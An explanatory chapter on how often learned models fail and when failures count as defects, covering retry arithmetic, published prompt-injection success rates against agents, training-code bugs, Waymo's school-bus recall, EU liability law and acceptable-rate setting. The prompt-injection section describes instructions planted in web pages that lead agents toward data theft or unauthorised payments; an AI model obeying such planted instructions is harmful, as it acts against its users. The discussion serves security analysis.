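A random sample of past scans is a fair guide to the scans a cancer detector will see in future, because patients don't choose their scans to fool it. Past email is a less reliable guide for a spam filter, because spammers keep changing their messages until some get through.

Suppose a filter sorts 99.99 percent of test messages correctly. A spammer finds one spam message the filter accepts and sends two million copies. If a million ordinary messages arrive the same day, the filter misclassifies about 100 of them and all two million copies, or about two thirds of the day's messages. The test result was sound, and the filter has not changed since.

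Testing estimates how often a model fails under its operational profile, the mix of inputs it gets in ordinary use. An attacker can choose how often the model gets each input, though not which inputs it gets wrong, so a single failing input is enough to raise the failure rate to 100 percent. For example, anyone who knows that `next_date` lacks the century rule can make it fail every time by asking for the day after 28 February 1900.

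Average-case failure is the failure rate over a typical mix of inputs. A system fails in the worst case if any permitted input makes it fail. A tester can settle the worst case for `next_date` by running all 146,097 dates, but nobody can run every possible message through a spam filter. In practice, the risk depends on how much work an attacker needs to find a failing input, and a low average rate offers only modest protection. If one spam message in 10,000 gets through, a spammer who writes messages at random needs 10,000 tries on average, which a program can easily make. Spammers who study which messages the filter blocks will probably need far fewer.

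### The arithmetic of retries

An attacker can fail many times and still succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to wrong outputs in ordinary use.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
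| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To hold an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1 percent chance overall, a defence can let through only about one attempt in 10,000.

Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the table shows. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.01 percentage points. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 78 percent, compared with 63 percent if the chance stays at 1 percent. If each failure adds 0.1 percentage points, it is 99.8 percent.

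### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or documents it reads as one long sequence of tokens. Markers may show where each part begins, but only training leads the model to obey some parts and treat others as information. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting instructions into the text so that the model follows them against the wishes of the people it works for. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, describes it as an attack on applications built on language models.

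Laboratories publish test results for such attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a direct attack, users try to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using. In an indirect attack, a third party puts instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. Indirect attacks are particularly dangerous for agents, which may read a stranger's web page while they have access to their user's email or money.

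### Published success rates

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect attacks in 99.79 percent of queries, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded against Astra about 0.01 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a direct-attack success rate of about 0.05 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

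The security firm Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 selected indirect attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the 0.21 percent rate from OpenAI's own test, the figure for Astra would have been about 3 percent, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger or its scenarios harder to defend.

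Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better on a Gray Swan test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers had a 2.0 percent chance of success within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents running in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The rule of three supports a claim that the same attacker would succeed in fewer than about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios, but only if the 129 were a random sample. Both companies have since released newer models.

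An older model shows how success grows with persistence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, an attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others all 100 fail. The formula therefore overstates the danger to an average target. But attackers can often choose their targets as well as their inputs, and they have good reason to choose weak ones.

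### How much depends on the test

The same model can have very different failure rates in different settings. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to message his email assistant, which ran on the same model, and try to extract a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts worked.

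Those 6,000 emails came from whoever felt like taking part, and a more skilled attacker might have succeeded quickly, so the rule of three can't be used to conclude that attacks succeed less than once in 2,000 times. An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. SecurityBrief describes an evaluation by Google DeepMind in which basic defences greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks but were less effective against attackers who adapted to them.

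Attack success rates from different laboratories are easy to misinterpret when the tests differ. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which seems to mean that 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded, while Anthropic reported a 31.5 percent success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards. These figures don't show which model is safer because, as VentureBeat points out, OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of system, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model. Results vary by test even for Opus 4.8 alone, where the 31.5 percent is nearly six times the 5.5 percent from Gray Swan's test, which allowed 15 attempts.

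### Whether 99 percent is a failing grade

Willison (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older flaw in database code. He uses the comparison to reject the common argument that a defence which works 99 percent of the time is still worthwhile because no security measure is perfect.

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by inserting text that a visitor typed, the database may carry out part of that text as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. This works for every possible text, including those that no attacker has thought of yet. A programmer may forget to use parameterized queries somewhere, but once someone reports the mistake, fixing it restores full protection. Willison argues that if the method were only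 99 percent effective, nothing people do online with such databases would be safe.

Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, applies a similar standard to products that advertise protection against 95 percent of prompt injections, writing that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Attackers can retry, and if their attempts are independent, they have a better than even chance of beating a 95 percent defence within 14 tries and a 99 percent defence within 69.

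SQL injection can be fully fixed because the rule "never run the visitor's text as a command" is a specification that the database can enforce without understanding the text. A language model has to interpret a web page to summarise it, and the same fitted numbers that let it read the page also determine whether it obeys an instruction there. More training can make the model obey such instructions less often, but it doesn't supply a rule that covers every page. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

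### What attack rates are still good for

Willison's figure of 100 percent applies to only one kind of flaw. A website with flawless database queries can still have weak passwords, a badly configured server or an undiscovered bug in its operating system, and companies run such websites anyway. Every deployed system has vulnerabilities, so buyers have to accept some.

Security engineers also accept some measures that work only with high probability. If a bank assigns four-digit PINs at random and blocks a card after three wrong guesses, a thief who finds the card has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing its PIN. That rate is acceptable partly because it holds for every thief, since skill doesn't help anyone guess a random number. The 0.21 percent for GPT-6 Astra was measured only on the attacks that OpenAI tried, and a better attack may succeed much more often. An attacker may therefore be able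 to lower a measured 99 percent, which is a bigger weakness than its falling short of 100.

Even so, rates from the same test can show which defence works better. Anthropic ran an adaptive attacker against browser agents, with 100 attempts per environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced that to 7.6 percent, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4 percent. Each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could easily explain the first reduction but is unlikely to explain the second. The improved safeguards still protect poorly against a persistent attacker, since at a 1.4 percent success rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 76 percent of the time.

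Defences can also have little effect on ordinary use. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini model on examples of indirect attacks and reported that attacks succeeded less often, without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. A developer has good reason to make such an improvement even if some attacks still work.

Success rates also affect the cost of an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. On OpenAI's tests, that average rose from about 27 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 476 for GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt costs ten cents, a success costs about $2.70 against the older model and about $48 against the newer one, so an attack that earns $10 per success is profitable only against the older model. A lower success rate may not make attacks unprofitable when attempts are almost free. If a million agents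 read the same malicious web page and 0.21 percent of them obey it, the attacker gains control of 2,100 agents by publishing one page. An attacker would also publish the most effective page available, so the real number could be far higher.

Limiting the number of attempts helps against an attacker who has a single target. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, blocking the attacker after ten tries reduces the chance of at least one success to about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent over 100 tries. Irarrázaval's experiment hit such a limit by accident when Google suspended the assistant's email account for receiving too many messages.

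A company can also use a success rate to estimate its losses. Suppose a shop's agent can refund up to $50 at a time and faces 10,000 attempted attacks a month. If 0.21 percent succeed, the shop should expect about 21 fraudulent refunds, costing at most $1,050. If someone finds an attack that always works, the same number of attempts could cost $500,000, unless the shop has set a fixed monthly limit on refunds. A leaked medical record is harder to budget for, because one successful attack may do all the damage and nobody can reverse it.

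## When a wrong output still counts as a defect

Some of a learned model's wrong outputs come from a flaw that somebody could find and repair, but the flaw can go unnoticed when the model's average accuracy is high. A shop that budgets for fraudulent refunds and a hospital that buys a detector with 96 percent accuracy both accept some wrong outputs, which is reasonable for mistakes nobody can prevent.

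### Coding mistakes that accuracy does not reveal

Developers don't write a learned model, but they do write the programs that train and run it, which are conventional software and can have conventional defects. A wrong sign in a training program departs from an exact formula, just as the faulty `next_date` departs from the calendar. The wrong sign is harder to notice, though, because nobody knows in advance how accurate the model should be. If the model scores 91 percent, a bug may have lowered its score by two points, but so may mislabelled examples or an unsuitable method.

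Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, tested how often implementation bugs go unnoticed. They took the code for two training methods from scikit-learn, a popular free library: a small neural network and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. They used a tool to make 1,308 faulty copies, each with one altered line, such as a plus in place of a minus. They ran every copy on nine data sets and compared its accuracy with the original's.

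The altered line never executed in 46 percent of the runs, and it executed without changing accuracy in another 25 percent. The program crashed, hung or reported an error in 22 percent. Accuracy changed in only 7 percent, and about one in seven of those runs scored higher than the original.

Many of the silent changes may be harmless, and some alter nothing of substance. Others are in code that the nine data sets happened not to use, and they could cause problems on a tenth data set. Thirteen copies, or 1 percent, came close to this pattern, losing at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on one data set but no more than five on any other. In one of them, a plus had replaced a minus in the logistic regression code. Its accuracy changed by at most about one point on eight data sets but fell by 38 points on the ninth, where the task was to sort people into eight classes by height and weight.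 The library's own tests missed that copy and one other of the thirteen.

Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits, once with a probably correct program and once with a copy containing a planted fault. The two accuracy curves were indistinguishable. Nakajima then used each trained model to distort the training images slightly, and used each program to train a new model on the images its first model had distorted. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about 10 percentage points for the original program and about 40 for the faulty one. The experiment shows that measuring accuracy can fail to reveal a fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens because it covered only one fault and one data set.

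Both studies used small models, but much larger ones have had similar trouble. In September 2025 Anthropic described three bugs in the software that ran its Claude models, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The stray characters count as a defect rather than part of an expected error rate because they came from an ordinary bug that engineers could repair.

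### Errors concentrated on one kind of input

A model can also fail the same people every time without any mistake in its code. For example, the train obstacle detector in *Planning for Mistakes* misses wheelchair users. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one image in 10,000. A detector that missed all of them and got everything else right would be 99.99 percent accurate. A detector with the same accuracy whose misses were spread evenly over all kinds of image would almost always detect a wheelchair user on the track.

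Testers can hardly tell these two detectors apart with an ordinary test. In 10,000 randomly chosen images, they should expect one wheelchair user, and they have a 37 percent chance of getting none. A single miss would look like bad luck. Thirty extra images of wheelchair users would distinguish the detectors, because only the first would miss them all.

The cause may be a gap in the training data. Kästner describes a similar model that detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because its training images contained none. Developers can collect such images and retrain the model. Even without a full specification, anyone can state that a train must detect people on the track. A detector that misses every wheelchair user therefore has a defect, even if its average accuracy is high.

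Errors concentrated in one kind of input don't by themselves prove a defect. The 100 patients' indistinguishable scans are also one kind of input, and no repair would let a detector tell from the scans alone which 20 patients have cancer.

### Waymo's school bus recall

American regulators have already dealt with self-driving cars that repeatedly drove around stopped school buses. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. Many of the incidents happened in Texas, where drivers must stay stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals.

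Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall in December. The cars had received 12 citations for this but caused no collisions.

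The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and listed all of them as having the defect. Most had probably never passed a stopped bus, but they all ran the same software and would have done the same thing in the same situation. Waymo didn't say whether the part it changed was a learned model, and the recall didn't depend on that.

Waymo's good overall safety record did not prevent the recall. Its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant recognising when their behaviour should be better. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the recall report does not give that rate or Waymo's own.

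Waymo believed its repair was sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district had already complained of five incidents after the company assured it that an update would solve the problem.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

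In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

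The disagreement is partly about what the defect was. If it was the change made in August, Waymo may well have fixed it completely. If it was the tendency to pass stopped school buses, fixing the prediction software would not be enough, because a wrong answer from a remote assistant can also cause a car to pass one.

Waymo has recalled its software for other recurring behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. Another NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that might enter closed construction zones on motorways and keep driving at speed. Waymo was still developing a repair when that notice went out, so it restricted motorway driving in the meantime.

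### What the law counts as defective

Product liability law has its own definition of "defect". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither the maker's specification nor the victim's own expectations are decisive. An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

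Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but information does not. An e-book that gives a wrong drug dose is therefore not covered. It is less clear whether a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose is a software failure or merely wrong information, and courts may have to decide.

They have had no chance to do so yet. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law takes effect on the same date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but one that is substantially changed by a later software update counts as a new product.

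Several of the new rules limit how far a maker can protect itself by announcing a failure rate. Courts must consider how a product is presented, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a "99 percent accurate" label is not a complete defence. A maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users, which would count against an obstacle detector that misses wheelchair users. If a product is meant to prevent damage, like a smoke alarm, failing to prevent it also counts against the product.

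The same test allows some wrong outputs. People can hardly be entitled to expect a cancer detector to find a tumour that no method could detect in the scan. A detector with 96 percent accuracy isn't defective merely because a rival reaches 98 percent. A maker can also escape liability for a defect by proving that no one could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

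A single event can be enough to establish a defect. Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a defect is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of this complexity. The maker can try to rebut either presumption. A recall like Waymo's would be relevant evidence, but it would not create a presumption by itself.

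The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not make a company that sells such an agent cover such financial losses.

### A wrong answer from an airline

Other branches of law can cover financial losses. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on such a loss in Moffatt v. Air Canada. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, travelled and then applied, but the airline refused because its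 policy ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

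The decision against Air Canada rested on a lack of care, so a company that could show thorough testing might have done better. The decision did not depend on the chatbot's accuracy on other questions or on how the chatbot worked, about which Air Canada supplied no information. The ruling does not bind other courts.

### What separates a defect from an expected error

Five considerations help to decide whether a wrong output is a defect and what to do about it: whether its cause is known, whether it recurs, whether a repair is available, what harm it could do, and whether it breaks a rule or promise.

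| Case | Known cause? | Recurs? | Repair available? | Possible harm | Rule or promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in logistic regression | Yes | On some data | Yes | Depends on the use | The method's formula |
| Detector that misses wheelchair users | Probably a gap in the training data | Yes | Probably | Death | A train must not ignore people on the track |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Yes, for the August release | Yes | Under investigation | Death | Traffic law |
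| Air Canada's chatbot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Loss of money | The reduction it offered |
| Tumour that no method could see in the scan | Yes, missing information | Yes | Not with the same scan | Death | None |

Whether a wrong output counts as a defect depends mostly on whether it breaks a rule or promise, as it does for ordinary programs. Missing the invisible tumour can be fatal, and the failure recurs, but it isn't a defect because nobody could reasonably have promised to find the tumour. Severity matters more in deciding what to do about a defect. Intel's Pentium and Microsoft's Excel both had defects that most users never noticed, and Microsoft chose not to fix the one in Excel.

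A wrong output can also count as a defect before a repair is ready, as when Waymo recalled its software over construction zones before it had a repair. But if a repair exists, it is much harder to call the failure unavoidable.

An error's cause and recurrence are mainly evidence of a defect. Twelve citations for the same manoeuvre within two months are hard to explain as bad luck, and regulators could investigate the pattern before they knew its cause.

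### Expected errors and responsibility

Some critics object that calling errors expected protects the people responsible for them. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that software developers could avoid blame by describing bugs as inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes this excuse more believable, since some misclassification really is unavoidable. Developers even take perfect accuracy as a sign that a model has memorised its training examples.

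Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. If it reaches that accuracy, its developers can call every misdiagnosis expected. If it does much worse, they can blame an unspecified bug instead of admitting that they were negligent or that the model works poorly on new patients. In both cases, an injured patient may find nobody who will take responsibility for the harm.

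The errors that seem inevitable also change over time. A mistake that once seemed unavoidable can look careless after debugging tools improve. Similarly, developers could more easily excuse a language model for inventing birthdays before other models declined to answer such questions.

A declared rate can also work against developers, because it gives a hospital an agreed standard to hold them to. Suppose they promised 94 percent accuracy on patients like the hospital's own, and the detector misdiagnoses 100 of its next 1,000 patients. At that accuracy, the hospital should expect about 60 misdiagnoses, and the probability of 100 or more by chance is less than one in a million. The developers then have to explain what went wrong.

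This reply helps the hospital more than its patients. The detector misdiagnosed 100 patients, 40 more than promised, but nobody can tell which 40 are the excess. If it had misdiagnosed exactly 60, the developers would have kept their promise, even if most of the 60 had dark skin. Developers can also promise only 85 percent accuracy and meet that target easily. Cooper and colleagues accept that agreed standards provide a baseline for judging departures from expected behaviour, but add that standards alone don't guarantee accountability. Moffatt recovered the money without having to show that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong more often than anyone had promised.

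## How an acceptable failure rate is set

A hospital that holds developers to a promised failure rate still needs a reason to think the rate is low enough. It can compare the harm from the model's mistakes with the harm from not using the model, work back from a limit on accidents, compare the model with the people who do the job now, or look for a number in a law or technical standard. Each method involves a judgement about which harms are tolerable, even when the result looks like a calculation.

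### Weighing misses against false alarms

The cost method multiplies the rate of each kind of mistake by what that mistake costs, adds the results, and compares the total with the alternative. Detectors A and B, for example, both read 96 percent of their test images correctly. Detector A misses 10 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 3.3 percent of healthy people, while B misses 30 percent and wrongly flags 1.1 percent. Suppose a clinic wants to screen 100,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, and a false alarm costs $500 in further examinations. The table tries two values for a missed cancer:

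| | Detector A | Detector B | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| False alarms | 3,330 | 1,110 | 0 |
| Cost per person if a miss counts as $20,000 | $18.65 | $11.55 | $20.00 |
| Cost per person if a miss counts as $100,000 | $26.65 | $35.55 | $100.00 |

At the lower value, B is the better choice and A barely improves on no screening. At the higher value, A is better. A finds 20 more cancers than B but flags 2,220 more healthy people, so the two are equally good when one missed cancer counts as much as 111 false alarms. The table doesn't include the cost of the scans. If a scan cost more than $8.45, even B would be worse than no screening at the lower value.

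The choice depends as much on how common cancer is among the patients as on how harmful each kind of error is. On the original test set, where one patient in ten had cancer, A found 20 more cancers and raised 20 more false alarms. A hospital with similar patients should therefore prefer A if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

The same costs determine the threshold at which a detector should say "yes". If a false alarm costs c, a miss costs m, and a person has probability p of having cancer, flagging that person costs (1 − p) × c on average and not flagging costs p × m. Flagging is cheaper when

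p > c / (c + m)

If a false alarm is assigned a cost of $500 and a miss a cost of $20,000, the detector should flag anyone whose chance of cancer is above 2.4 percent. If the cost of a miss is set at $100,000 instead, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent. These thresholds work only if the detector's scores are reliable as probabilities.

The weak point in setting an acceptable failure rate is deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices behind accuracy figures, using software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, as its example. The paper points out that any fixed weighting of the two mistakes assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

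A clinic that refuses to name an exchange rate still applies one when it chooses a detector. Choosing B for its screening programme treats a missed cancer as less serious than 111 false alarms, even if nobody did the calculation, and ranking detectors by plain accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Some developers report an F-score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number. Its formula has a setting that gives one of them more weight, but the effect is not proportional to the setting, so an outsider can't easily work out what exchange rate the developers used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour separate figures, which at least let a buyer see how many extra false alarms come with each extra cancer detected.

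### From a safety target to a limit per image

Safety engineers usually start from accidents instead of prices, sorting possible failures by severity and setting a lower maximum probability for each more severe class. In civil aviation, according to Pai, a "minor" failure slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers physical discomfort or slightly increases the crew's work. It may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, which is a million times stricter.

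Connecting these targets to learned models took some time. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) concluded in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that the safety standards of the time did not allow requirements with an explicit probability of failure for such software. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that an upper limit on a model's error rate be calculated and used to calculate accident risk. But the mathematical limits then available for large neural networks were orders of magnitude away from measured error rates.

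Pai works in the other direction, from the accident limit down to the model. The example system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to look for No Entry signs, and warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The full system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure.

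The limit for the warning is therefore 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, or about 4 in 1,000 over an average four-hour flight. Pai adapts an earlier safety assessment that gives the learned component a tenth of that limit, 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the limit to 2 in 10,000, which is in effect a limit for each sign.

The next step depends on how long the system has to find a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector receives 12 images.

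The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss on one image, and C(12, k) the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Then

probability of failing to confirm = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

where the sum runs from k = 7 to k = 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 1 in 20,000. A system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000 can therefore use a detector that misses one image in ten. Someone who knew only that the detector was 90 percent accurate might well have rejected it.

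The limit depends on the rule for confirming signs. If five detections were enough, the detector could miss the sign in a little over 17 percent of images, but the system would also confirm more signs that aren't there. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and admits that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The formula also assumes that misses on the 12 images are independent, which Pai concedes they are not. Pai rules out this assumption when engineers check the finished component, and argues that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. Pai derived the requirements mathematically from the target, so a component that engineers have verified against all of them will also meet the target.

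The separate check is the more convincing defence. If glare spoiled all 12 images of one in every ten signs, the detector could still meet the 10 percent requirement, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. The limit per image is therefore safe only together with the limit per sign. Pai keeps both. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure to show that the system meets the limit per sign.

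The target can also be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. At an airport where aircraft pass ten signs per flight instead of two, the limit per sign should be 4 in 100,000. A missed warning is minor only while the pilots are looking out of the window. If they come to rely on the system, the same failure belongs in a more serious class, and the detector's 10 percent failure rate is no longer acceptable.

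### Comparison with people

A hospital can set an acceptable failure rate without prices or severity classes by asking whether a model does at least as well as its current staff. The best evidence from such a comparison comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists (Lund University).

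| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

If AI made no difference to sensitivity, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. Chance could easily explain the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. The trial is good evidence for screening with AI support, but it doesn't show how the AI system would do alone, since a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

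Even this comparison needed a tolerance. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to many more cancers being found between screenings, and the researchers had set the limit in advance at 20 percent more. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the result passed because even the upper end was below the limit. If the rate really had been 20 percent higher, about 35 more women in every 100,000 would have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Setting the limit there meant accepting any smaller increase in a method that saves radiologists' time.

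People differ in skill, so a hospital has to decide whom to compare a model with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. A melanoma detector that replaced the dermatologists would have to be better than they are, but one that only supported the general practitioners could be less accurate and still help. If a model does something nobody did before, there is no human record to compare it with.

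Matching the average human failure rate may not be enough if the machine's failures are correlated. Suppose radiologists at 100 hospitals each miss 20 percent of cancers, and a single model that also misses 20 percent replaces them all. The expected number of missed cancers is the same, but a patient with doubts could no longer get a second opinion from a radiologist with different weaknesses, because every hospital would give the same answer. A faulty update could also lower sensitivity at all 100 hospitals on the same day. The Swedish method kept some protection against this because radiologists still read the images, but if the AI system wrongly scored a cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist might read the images instead of two.

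A model may also fail on different patients than radiologists do. Suppose 20 of 100 cancers are in women with dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. Radiologists miss 4 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, while a model misses 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. Both miss 20 of the 100 cancers, but switching to the model would triple the misses among women with dense tissue and halve them among the rest.

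In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was higher with AI regardless of age or breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without. Sensitivity did not improve for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The trial can't show whether AI support missed some cancers that two radiologists would have found, because each woman was in only one group. A net gain of about 7 cancers in every 100 could mean 7 more found and none lost, or 15 more found and 8 lost.

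Human performance can also be a poor standard. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that five other vehicles also drove past. Passing it was still unacceptable, because the law sets the standard in that case.

### What European law requires

Most laws are less clear about accuracy than the one about school buses. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life (Article 15). These systems include AI for certain uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products. A melanoma detector would probably count as one. Suppliers must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

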